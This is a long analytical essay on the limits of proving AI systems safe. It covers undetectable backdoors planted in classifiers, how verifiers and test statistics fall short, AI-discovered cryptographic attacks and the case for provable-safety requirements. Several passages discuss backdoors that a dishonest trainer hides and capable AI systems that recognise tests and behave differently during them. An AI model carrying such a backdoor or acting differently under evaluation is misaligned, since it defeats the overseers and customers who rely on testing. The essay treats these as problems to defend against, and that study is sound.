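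Another construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can read every weight. It applies to simple networks whose training begins with a random choice of hidden features. The dishonest company draws these features from a secretly altered distribution that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can distinguish from the correct one. Goldwasser and colleagues have not extended this proof to large language models. According to Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, the state of the field reminded Vaikuntanathan of cryptography in the 1950s and 1960s, when cryptographers were starting to build systems that worked but lacked a comprehensive theory.

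The result also limits what verifiers can do. A sound verifier can't certify a backdoored classifier as robust to slight changes, because the classifier isn't robust. If a fast, sound verifier certified most honest classifiers of the same kind, its verdicts could be used to tell which classifiers had backdoors, which the theorem rules out. So where such a backdoor is truly undetectable, every fast and sound verifier must also fail to certify most honest classifiers, and the customer usually can't get a certificate even if the company did nothing wrong.

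By the same argument, if a verifier proves that no change of up to $8/255$ alters a classifier's answer to a particular image, then no backdoor can use a change that small on that image, whoever trained the classifier. A backdoor that responds to a larger change, such as a sticker in one corner, could still exist. Customers buying a model for high-stakes use could therefore insist on a type of network that verifiers can handle, even though it is less accurate.

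The customer can also change how the classifier runs by adding noise to the input, as in randomized smoothing. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this can neutralise backdoors that depend on slight changes to the input. The customer has to add the noise, since the company could tamper with that step too. Neither remedy is available in a satisfactory form for language models, so a buyer has to trust the training or restrict what the model can do, for example by denying it access to a payment system so that a backdoor can't make it send money.

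### What the theorems leave possible

None of these theorems rules out universal robustness for one system and a fixed list of threats. They rule out some ways of achieving it, such as a verifier that works for every program, and they limit how useful some systems can be.

Pérez-Acle gives an exact condition for a gatekeeper that always reaches a decision. Let $P$ be the set of safe programs and $O$ the smaller set that the gatekeeper must admit to be useful. It needs a set $A$ such that

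$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P,$$

and a procedure that always determines whether a program belongs to $A$. The gatekeeper admits the programs in $A$ and rejects the rest. If $O$ contains every safe program, Rice's theorem makes this impossible. If $O$ contains only the programs that users need, it may be easy. Systems that people use every day already work with restrictions of this sort or avoid the question by controlling a program as it runs.

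| Mechanism | What it allows | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier for eBPF, small programs that run inside the Linux kernel | Programs that it can prove safe | Some safe programs, which it rejects |
| Proof-carrying code | Programs that arrive with a proof it can check | Safe programs that have no such proof |
| Computation limit on the Ethereum blockchain | Any program, for a limited number of steps | Tasks that need more steps |
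| Runtime monitor | Any program, until it attempts a forbidden operation | Completion of the tasks that it interrupts |

The loss of usefulness can be small or large. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. Methods that never certify an unsafe program certified 98.2% of the programs as safe. In another experiment, he classified every possible machine with a given small number of states. A crude rule that accepts a machine only if it does not contain the forbidden operation accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

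The wording of a rule also affects whether anyone can certify it. A record of a program's behaviour can establish that it has done something, such as obtaining a signed approval before writing any file, but not that it will never do something, because the next step may break the rule. A promise to answer every customer eventually is even harder to certify, since a customer who is still waiting may or may not get an answer later. With a fixed deadline and a fixed number of customers, a checker can settle the matter by running the program. Pérez-Acle advises rule writers to prefer rules that a visible event can settle. But files written after a signed approval can still be harmful, so whoever writes the specification has to decide whether an approval is enough.

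## What can be said about risks nobody has listed

Even if a developer meets the standard, with a useful system and a sound proof for every threat class in $K$, users could still be unpleasantly surprised. The certified spam filter shows what kinds of surprise remain.

| What is new | Example | Does a proof for every listed class cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| An attack in a listed class | Six misspellings in a combination that no spammer has tried | Yes |
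| A class of attack | A forged sender, before anyone added forged senders to the list | Usually not |
| A harm | The filter hides most genuine mail written in Welsh | No |

Covering attacks that nobody has written yet, as the spam certificates do, is the main advantage of proof over testing.

A proof sometimes covers a new class if its set $A_k$ is broad enough. For example, a new style of planted instruction still can't add steps to CaMeL's fixed plan. Developers therefore get more protection from describing what an attacker can touch than from listing attack techniques. But such a description can have gaps, as when it covers only texts and leaves out an attacker who watches when messages arrive.

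A harm that the specification omits is harder to deal with, because the system can cause it while satisfying every $\varphi_k$. The spam filter may even meet its usefulness floor, if so few users write in Welsh that losing their mail barely changes the average. Chlorofluorocarbons are a historical example. Around 1930, refrigerators ran on gases that were poisonous or flammable, and chemists developed these compounds as a replacement that was neither. They were right on both counts. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that chlorine from the compounds could destroy the ozone layer. More tests for poison and fire would never have revealed this. (Some product-liability laws excuse a producer if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.)

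### Failure-free hours

Testers who run a system and watch for failures don't need a list of causes. They can count a failure whatever caused it, as long as somebody recognises it as one. Statistics from such tests can therefore, at least in principle, put an upper limit on how often new classes of problem occur.

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that it runs for $T$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda T}$. If it has done so, the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

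$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also gives the earlier result that 3,000 random messages without a failure support an upper limit of about one in a thousand on the failure rate.

Aviation authorities require catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A single failure would raise the testing time needed to about 4.7 billion hours.

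In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long testers would have to wait to see a failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for a single failure is 1,141,550 years with one copy on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies.

They also considered whether engineers could save time by fixing faults and projecting the improvement forward. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs. But at ten inputs a second, testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last of those faults.

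Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion in 1993 by a Bayesian route. If every failure rate seems equally likely at the start, then after $t_0$ hours without failure the chance of surviving another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about one chance in a million of lasting a billion hours. Anyone who wants to be more confident than this needs evidence beyond the test, such as a proof.

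Popular AI models can accumulate operating hours faster than aircraft. A million copies of a model running at once accumulate three billion hours in 125 days. However, those hours come after release, and they count as evidence only if the developer leaves the model unchanged. Someone also has to notice the failures, and bad advice is much harder to notice than a crashed aeroplane.

Developers can estimate the risk of some rare failures before release. In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic estimated, for each query in a test set, the probability that a model would respond with a particular kind of bad behaviour, even when that probability was far too small to show up in a handful of responses. They found that the largest probabilities grow predictably as the number of queries increases, which let them forecast the risk for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.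 The method covers untested queries, but it can't forecast a behaviour that nobody thought to look for.

### Classes seen only once

A different estimate uses the findings themselves. Suppose a red team makes 1,000 independent findings and sorts them into classes, and 12 of the classes contain just one finding. The chance that the next finding belongs to a new class is then about

$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{12}{1{,}000} = 1.2\%,$$

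where $f_1$ is the number of classes seen once and $n$ the number of findings. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, his wartime colleague in codebreaking.

The estimate works by treating each of the 1,000 findings as if it were the latest to arrive. A finding would then be the first of its class only if its class contains no other finding, which is true of 12 of them. The estimate is uncertain because 12 is a small number. If five other classes have appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.3% to 2.1%.

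The result depends heavily on the level of detail $g$. If the red team treats every distinct message as its own class, all 1,000 classes have one member and the estimate is 100%. If it puts every message under "prompt injection", the estimate is zero. The estimate also doesn't indicate how bad the next new class will be.

Marcel Böhme brought this kind of estimate to software testing in 2018. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to try to make it crash. Böhme compared it to an ecologist who catches animals to estimate how many species remain unseen. The species are the parts of a program's code that an input reaches. If a million random inputs have reached ten parts of the code exactly once each, the chance that the next input reaches new code is at most about one in 100,000. If no input has caused a crash yet, this is also a rough upper limit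 on the chance that the next one exposes an error in new code.

### Attackers don't sample at random

Both the rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate assume that future cases come from the same source as past ones. An attacker breaks this assumption on purpose. Suppose one message in ten million makes a chatbot reveal private data. A tester who tries 100,000 random messages has a 99% chance of missing the problem. An attacker who finds such a message can send it repeatedly, and the chatbot will reveal private data every time.

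Böhme and two colleagues measured a mild version of this effect in 2021. Modern fuzzers adapt by keeping inputs that reached new code and varying them, so their chance of finding a given error rises during the test. The usual estimates assume that this chance stays constant, and they came out much too low. An engineer who relied on them might have to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. The researchers could derive better estimates because they knew how a fuzzer adapts, but nobody has that information about a human attacker.

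Findings about AI systems are also probably not independent. When someone publishes a new jailbreak, others try variations on it, and the many similar findings make new classes look rarer than they are. A bounty that pays extra for novelty has the opposite effect.

A system's good record can stop being evidence of safety when its environment changes, even if nobody is attacking it. The first Ariane 5 rocket failed about 40 seconds after launch in June 1996. Its guidance system reused software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket picked up horizontal speed faster, and one number grew too large for the space the software had reserved for it. No number of successful Ariane 4 flights could have revealed this problem, because Ariane 4 never picked up horizontal speed that quickly.

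### Tests with held-out attacks

Researchers can imitate an unknown type of risk by leaving a known type out of the system's training. In 2019 Daniel Kang and colleagues trained image classifiers against one type of attack and tested them on others, including images with artificial fog and snow. Resistance to one type often did not carry over to the others. A later version of their benchmark added eighteen new attacks.

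In 2023 Sihui Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended classifiers against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. Average results had improved over the years, but every classifier did worse than random guessing against the attack that fooled it most often.

These tests measured accuracy under particular attacks. Jiang and colleagues went further and tried to certify their networks against changes not used in training. The table gives the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three such changes. The Joint version of CURE trains the network on the sum of its errors for $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ changes.

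| Training | Rotation up to 10° | Rotation up to 2° with slight shearing | Slight rotation, scaling, contrast and brightness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 27.8% | 33.2% | 23.3% | 28.1% |
| $\ell_2$ only | 36.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.2% |
| CURE from the start | 34.2% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 32.9% |
| CURE Joint | 35.0% | 41.4% | 28.2% | 34.9% |

Training for two norms raised the average by up to 6.8 percentage points, so some robustness does carry over to changes outside the training. The $\ell_2$ network shows why one held-out test is not enough. It had the best result for rotation alone, so researchers who tested only rotation would have ranked it first. Against an attacker who can repaint a two-by-two-pixel patch, both single-norm networks had a certified share of zero on CIFAR-10. The best version of CURE reached 16.0%, but CURE Joint reached only 0.2%.

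The networks had not been trained on rotation, but the researchers already knew about it. Certifying a network against rotation requires a verifier designed for rotations, and nobody can build one until someone has described the change. Held-out tests therefore measure how well robustness carries over to classes of attack that people have already thought of. Robustness may carry over less well to a class that nobody has thought of, because that class may be less like the training attacks.

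Another option is to have the system detect unfamiliar inputs and then slow down or ask for help. This works only if the system's internal description of its inputs separates the unfamiliar from the familiar, and no known method guarantees that for every new kind of input.

### Unconceived alternatives

Scientists face a version of the same problem. They often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they have considered. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that in the past it often was not. Scientists repeatedly settled on the best theory they had when nobody had thought of another that fitted the evidence equally well. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

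Stanford's main examples are nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Darwin supposed that every part of a parent's body sends out particles that build the same part in the child, so the parent's features help to cause the child's. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material.

A safety argument may include a rigorous proof ruling out each known way a system could fail. The conclusion that the system is safe also depends on the premise that the list of known failures is complete, and none of the proofs supports that premise.

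The philosopher Michael Devitt objects that scientific methods have improved, so the failures of Victorian biologists are weak evidence about scientists today. A more important objection for anyone trying to quantify unlisted risks is that a history of surprises records only the occasions when people missed something. Ten famous surprises could come from twenty cases or from twenty thousand. The growth of the threat lists has the same defect, since it gives no count of the systems that never met an unlisted threat.

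I think the objection succeeds against any particular figure, but Stanford doesn't need one. His examples show that failing to think of an alternative is poor evidence that none exists. How large a safety margin this justifies depends on the field, and estimating it requires counting the field's successes along with its failures.

### How often unbroken ciphers break

Cryptographic standards rest largely on resistance to known attacks. Cryptographers can often prove that anyone who breaks a system could also solve some mathematical problem, but nobody has proved that the problem is hard. They assume it is because capable people have tried to solve it for years and failed.

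In 2017 NIST published 69 complete submissions to a competition for post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but should withstand attacks by future quantum computers. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, checked which submissions had since been broken. He counted a system as broken if attacking its smallest version had proved easier than finding a key for AES-128, a widely used cipher, by brute-force search.

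| Group | Systems | Broken by late 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Of these, chosen by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Of these, not chosen | 20 | 2 | 10% |

A quarter of the systems that had survived every known attack in early 2019 were broken within five years. Bernstein (2023) pointed out that the rate was higher among those NIST selected. This may be because the selected systems attracted more attackers, in which case some of the others may be just as weak. The true rates could be higher for every group, since the table counts only published weaknesses.

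Bernstein also points out that a selection process that skips broken systems always has a perfect record on the day of selection. An AI system likewise has a perfect record when its developer has just patched it against every known attack. That record is evidence of robustness only after other people have had time to try new attacks.

In 2022, a few weeks after SIKE advanced to the fourth round of NIST's selection process, researchers published an attack that broke a version of it in about ten minutes on a single processor core. The attack used a theorem from 1997, before SIKE existed, but nobody had seen the connection until then.

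### The lattice attack of November 2026

The standards that NIST eventually chose include ML-KEM, which sets up encryption keys, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Both rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The underlying problem for ML-KEM is to find a secret list of numbers $s$ from

$$b = As + e \pmod{q},$$

where $A$ is a public table of numbers, $b$ is a public list, and $e$ is a list of small random errors. Without the errors, this would be a routine set of linear equations. With them, no efficient method is known.

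To keep keys short, the standards build $A$ from square blocks, each determined by its first row. The width of a block is its degree $n$, and the number of blocks along each side of $A$ is the rank $k$. ML-KEM uses $n = 256$ and $k = 2$, 3 or 4. The best practical attacks did not use this structure, so the designers estimated security as if it weren't there.

In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that when NIST settled on these designs in 2022, he asked why it didn't accept larger keys in exchange for a less structured problem. Bernstein's *Understanding lattice risks*, published on the cr.yp.to blog in June 2026, criticised a defence of ML-KEM that relied on there being no "known" attacks that exploit structure of rank two or more. Attacks on rank one had already made progress, and ML-KEM's designers had moved to higher rank in response. Bernstein asked whether higher rank would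 continue to resist attacks. He added that a claim to resist all known attacks of a certain description is empty if its author chose the description to leave out the attacks that work.

AI models had begun to find such attacks by then. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a July attack on HAWK, a candidate for a further signature standard. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the model, Claude Mythos Preview, took about 60 hours and cut the estimated work of breaking the smallest version from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of 67 million. Anthropic said the attack did not extend to lattice cryptography generally.

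Four months later, Anthropic published a different attack with a much wider target. It needs a quantum computer and exploits the block structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, gives its running time, leaving out less important factors, as

$$n^{\text{poly}(k)\,\log n}.$$

For a fixed rank, this grows far more slowly than anyone expected. As a simplified comparison, suppose one attack takes $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps and another takes $2^{n/10}$. At $n = 1{,}024$ they take roughly the same number of steps, about $2^{100}$ and $2^{102}$. Doubling $n$ raises the first attack to $2^{121}$ steps and the second to about $2^{205}$. Larger blocks therefore add much less protection against the new attack than designers had assumed.

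The attack doesn't break the standards. According to CIRG, it would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations against the smallest versions. The best conventional attack on the smallest version of ML-KEM was already far out of reach, at about $2^{151}$ operations according to ML-KEM's own documentation. Stronger versions of the standards raise $k$ and leave $n$ at 256, and the new attack slows down sharply as $k$ grows. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) therefore advised organisations already using the standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed change could introduce worse mistakes.

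Experts disagreed about how much had changed. Aaronson thinks the structured problems can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, and he expects people to reduce the enormous resources the attack needs. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, replies that weakening an assumption is different from breaking a system built on it. Both are right, because Aaronson is talking about the reason for trusting the standards and Knodel about the standards themselves. Anthropic said that its "long-term confidence" in two of the standards had fallen, according to a Reuters report quoted in Tsai (2026), *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. After assessing the results, NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. It also urged organisations to switch to them faster and called on cryptographers to re-evaluate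 their projections in light of what AI can now do.

Whether this was a new class of attack depends again on how specifically the class is described. Critics had warned for years about attacks that exploit the structure, but a fast quantum attack on structured lattices of small fixed rank was new. The critics' warnings didn't help anyone prove a design secure, because nobody knew how to show that every attack of that kind must fail, but they were still a good reason to choose a more cautious design.

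### What a failed search is worth

Anthropic also reported finding no better attack on the main unstructured lattice systems, or on either type with conventional computers. CIRG regard the results on unstructured lattices, which include new theoretical support, as meaningful evidence that those systems are secure. A failed search is stronger evidence of security if it was more likely to find a weakness. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a weakness exists, and the search would have found it half the time. Finding nothing lowers the chance of a weakness to about 5%. If the search would have found it 99% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

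A history of surprises leaves out the searches that found nothing, so it matters that CIRG ask AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. AI developers could publish the same information about unsuccessful red-team searches.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The weaknesses, which are unrelated to the lattice results, are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies are keeping the details secret. For years, people could truthfully say that these systems resisted every publicly known attack, but that record came mostly from human attackers, so it was a poor guide to what would happen once AI models were also searching for attacks.

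When two teams search for weaknesses separately, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many remain. Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of what the first team found, so its 15 are probably about half of the total. That suggests 30 weaknesses, of which the teams have found 25. The estimate is too low if the teams tend to miss the same weaknesses, as two similar AI models may well do. Anthropic and OpenAI have not disclosed how far their findings overlap.

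Cryptographers can prepare for the next surprise without an exact estimate. CIRG recommend standardising more varied designs, combining systems based on different mathematics, and building software so that engineers can replace a broken part quickly. As with two safety arguments, a combination helps most if its parts don't share a weakness, so two structured lattice systems would make a poor pair.

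The chatbot equivalent of quick replacement is a defence that learns from a new jailbreak after someone has used it. Alwin Peng and colleagues tested such defences in 2024. Their best method generated variations on a single example of each jailbreak strategy and trained a filter on them. It cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and that of a set of attacks unlike the examples by a factor of more than 15.

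## Whether proof should be a condition of deployment

A defence that learns from each new jailbreak is useful only if people can afford the first success. Where the first success could be a catastrophe, some researchers want developers to prove a system safe before deploying it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Testing cannot rule out catastrophic failure in very capable AI systems.
2. Proof can.
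3. Developers can get useful proofs at a bearable cost.
4. Regulators can check those proofs.

Most of the case for requiring proof comes from two papers with overlapping authors. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only way to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) also accept upper limits on the probability of harm, and they want research on weaker methods to continue alongside proof.

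The conclusion also depends on the value judgement that nobody should deploy a very capable system until someone has ruled out catastrophic failure. A person who expects such a system to produce new medicines may accept a small risk of such a failure, and so could agree with all four premises but still reject the rule.

### What tests miss in very capable systems

Dalrymple and colleagues note that users bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. They give two further reasons to expect tests to become less informative as systems improve. A capable system may notice signs that it is being tested and behave well because of them. Powerful AI will also change the world around it, so the conditions in which it is used will increasingly differ from those in which it was tested. For example, drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars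 as they get used to them, and a record of a million safe miles would then be a poor guide to future safety.

One objection to requiring proof is that engineers never rule out failure completely, and that tests combined with some understanding of a system can make failure very unlikely. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas the modern rate is below 0.4% per decade. They credit the improvement to a deeper theory of engineering. But engineers achieved it without machine-checked proofs, so the example supports theory in general more than it supports proof.

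However, some AI systems could recognise a test and behave differently during it, which a bridge cannot do. Premise 1 is strongest for these systems and for those that face determined attackers. It is weak for a system that tests show to be incapable of serious harm.

The effect of requiring proof depends heavily on the capability level at which the requirement begins. Dalrymple and colleagues expect stronger guarantees to become critical from the level that Anthropic called ASL-3, at which a model substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic first applied its safeguards for that level to a released model in May 2025. A proof requirement starting there could therefore have prevented the release of models that many people now use every day.

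### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues use "guaranteed safe AI" to mean systems with a quantitative guarantee built from a world model, a specification, and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, so the specification can cover those effects as well as the system's outputs. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes.

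Take a warehouse robot that brakes whenever a person comes within two metres. The specification is that it never hits anyone while moving. The world model contains the robot's speed $v$, its reaction time $\tau$, its braking deceleration $b$ and the greatest speed $w$ at which a person can approach. Before it stops, the robot travels $v\tau + v^2/2b$, and the person has time to cover $w(\tau + v/b)$. The robot is safe if

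$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} + w\left(\tau + \frac{v}{b}\right) < 2 \text{ metres}.$$

With $v = 2$ metres per second, $\tau = 0.1$ seconds, $b = 4$ metres per second squared and $w = 2$ metres per second, the left side is 1.9 metres. The proof is complete and covers every path the person might take.

For more complicated systems, the verifier may have to settle for a limit on probability. Let $\mathcal{W}$ be the set of worlds that the model allows. The guarantee is then

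$$\forall w \in \mathcal{W}: \quad P_w(S \text{ violates } \varphi) \leq \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the risk that society has agreed to tolerate. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verification methods from 0 to 10. Ad hoc tests are at level 1, automated red-teaming is at levels 4 and 5, and only levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees.

This approach lets developers specify the behaviour of a whole system even when they can't specify each part. Nobody can write down exactly what it means to recognise a pedestrian in a photograph, but "the car doesn't hit pedestrians" is much easier to state.

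### Proofs about the physical world

Tegmark and Omohundro defend premise 2 by pointing out that even a superintelligent system can't do what is provably impossible. They also argue from Gödel's completeness theorem (not his incompleteness theorem), by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They argue that because computers have finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must have a violation, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find.

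For a computer considered on its own, one could in principle check every state and either find a violation or prove that there is none. But a gigabyte of memory has about $10^{2{,}400{,}000{,}000}$ states, so the only proof may be far too long to write. For a computer that acts on the world, the axioms must also describe the world. If a robot's axioms leave out the floor, nobody can prove that the robot stops in time. The lack of a proof then shows only that the robot would fail to stop in time on some floor consistent with the axioms, and the actual floor may be dry. If the axioms wrongly include a dry floor, the proof is valid but the robot is unsafe.

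Andrew Dickson's 2024 critique of provable safety centered on the gap between symbols and the physical world. He argued that physics, chemistry and biology are nowhere near having the complete formal rules that such proofs would need. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes AI researcher Ben Goertzel's older objection that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories.

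Goertzel's objection is the easier one to answer. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that today's best theories are accurate under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. They concede much of Dickson's point about biology by acknowledging that even perfect physics would not be enough to determine which molecules are poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to measure.

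They have several replies to the remaining difficulty. One is to describe what people could do instead of predicting what they will do. The robot's proof does this by allowing for a person walking in any direction, without modelling their psychology. But this approach makes the robot less useful. To allow for someone running at five metres per second, it would need 3.7 metres' notice instead of 1.9.

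Another reply is to include the model's own errors in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a system proven safe in the model stays safe for $n$ real steps with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If the system takes one step a second and $\epsilon$ is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 99.6% for an hour, 92% for a day and only 7% for thirty days. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. But the guaranteed probabilities for thirty one-day approvals also multiply to 7%, unless someone improves the model in between.

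Proponents of safety proofs also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably could exist only if accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because a dangerous AI needs only one plan that works and can correct its mistakes along the way, while a safety guarantee has to cover everything the system might do. People may also be unable to read the AI's model. The proponents' best reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Testers also assume, often without saying so, that future conditions will resemble the test.

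The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects that safety in an open world can't be proven, because the system would have to measure its own ignorance perfectly to act cautiously whenever something new appeared. People keep inventing vehicles, for instance, and nobody can predict how riders will use them. He also thinks an organisation has to maintain safety by investigating near misses and updating the design. A proof obtained before deployment can't prevent budget cuts and staff turnover from undermining that work.

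Supporters can answer part of this by narrowing the claim. A car maker might prove that its car never causes a collision if its sensors work and other people keep to stated rules, without promising that no collision will occur. Dietterich suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. To handle new situations after deployment, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a monitor that compares observations with the world model, and a simple backup controller that takes over if the two don't match. The backup has to be able to finish safely, since switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. It can't help if the monitor doesn't detect the new situation.

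Premise 2 is therefore true only in a weaker form. A proof can rule out the failures that the specification describes, under the conditions that the model covers, provided that the real system matches the one in the proof. Bugs in verified software show that it may not match.

### The cost of proofs after 2026

Proofs are hard to find but easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a 300-line Python checker for the proof language Metamath. Finding a proof means searching through an enormous number of strings, but splitting the task makes the search much smaller. If a search for a 40-step proof has to consider $2^{40}$ possibilities, or about a trillion, two searches for 20-step proofs consider about two million in total.

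Until recently, verifying even small systems took a great deal of work. According to Ammann (2026) in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, verifying the operating-system kernel seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. The results could be excellent. Between 2012 and 2017, a US defence programme called HACMS built verified flight-control software, including some for a crewed helicopter, and expert red teams could not break it.

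AI is quickly reducing the expert labor that proofs require. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, on which ordinary AI models solved 27% to 82% of tasks with verified code, depending on the proof language. In 2026, AI models solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, and a computer can check some of the proofs. A shortage of people who can write proofs is now a much weaker argument against premise 3 than it was in 2023.

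A safety proof requires someone to first decide what to prove and how to model physical things such as floors or human cells. Famous mathematical problems don't involve the physical world, and mathematicians agreed on what would count as a solution long before anyone found one. Suppose a safety project needs 27 person-years for its proof and three for its specification and world model. If AI cuts the work of proving by a factor of a hundred, the total falls from 30 person-years to about 3.3. Cutting it further would save almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining work is deciding what to prove.

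AI can also help people write the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having it look for cases where two candidate specifications disagree. For example, "the robot never touches anyone" and "the robot never hits anyone while moving" differ when a worker leans against a parked robot. People can then decide which they meant. An AI that writes the specification without review could choose one that is trivial to satisfy. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let AI write the code and the proof but not the proof checker, and they want people to keep control of the specification.

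The recent successes in producing proofs concern mathematics and ordinary code, while the most capable AI systems are neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful systems with proofs will generally not be neural networks. They want AI to learn a skill as a neural network and then convert it into code that can carry a proof. They think this needn't reduce performance. But they admit that a system may need human-level intelligence to turn all its own knowledge into code, which could come too late. As an alternative, they propose that a second AI study the first one's network and extract the algorithms.

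It is easier to leave the network unchanged and have a small proven program check its actions before they take effect, as in the warehouse. This works if a simple rule can separate safe actions from dangerous ones. In city traffic, a rule strict enough to be proven safe may stop the car from driving well, and a looser rule may allow collisions.

Tegmark and Omohundro ask whether human survival is worth \$1 trillion or \$50 trillion, in a world economy of about \$105 trillion. Almost any price would be worth paying for a proof that secured survival, but the argument is much weaker if the proof depends on a doubtful world model. Dalrymple and colleagues make the more practical argument that developers could reuse specifications and verification tools for each new system, whereas they have to repeat a full set of tests every time.

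### What a regulator can check

A regulator with a reliable proof checker doesn't have to trust the developer or understand the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues think this could help rival countries reach agreements, as the ability to verify each other's nuclear activities did. Requiring proof would also let outsiders argue about a published specification instead of guessing at a company's private standards.

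Checking a proof's derivation is easier than checking its assumptions. An inspector can check the calculation of a warehouse robot's stopping distance in a minute, but has to visit the warehouse to find out whether the floor is dry, as the calculation assumes. The inspector also needs to know that the proof applies to the robot in use and not an earlier version. A digital fingerprint can show that the robot's software is identical to the version in the proof, but not that its brakes still work. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann lists how to confirm this match as an open problem, along with how companies can supply checkable proofs without revealing secrets.

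Tegmark and Omohundro compare their proposal with the US Food and Drug Administration, which makes companies show that a drug is safe before they sell it. The comparison supports placing the burden of proof on developers, but not requiring that proof to be mathematical, because drug regulators rely mostly on clinical trials, which are tests, and continue to watch for side effects after approval. Enforcement would also differ, because powerful computer chips would not run any program without a valid proof. That would require nearly every maker of such chips to cooperate, and it would not cover chips already in use.

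Few regulators could do the job now. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims and the lack of safety evidence before release. The UK's AI Security Institute is not a regulator and tests models with developers' voluntary cooperation. These gaps are a reason to build up regulators before imposing the rule, but not necessarily to abandon it.

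A legal requirement could also add to the false confidence that Cullen and colleagues fear certificates may create. If developers needed a proof to enter the market, they would have a reason to choose the easiest specification that the regulator accepts. Customers might then take legal approval to mean that the whole system was safe. A regulator could reduce this danger by setting the specification itself and by requiring tests and monitoring as well as a proof.

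### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest practical attempt to build guaranteed safe AI has already moved away from making proof a condition of deployment. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and runs until the end of 2027. It originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to check the actions of other AI systems. Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that the programme was intended to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through such gatekeepers.

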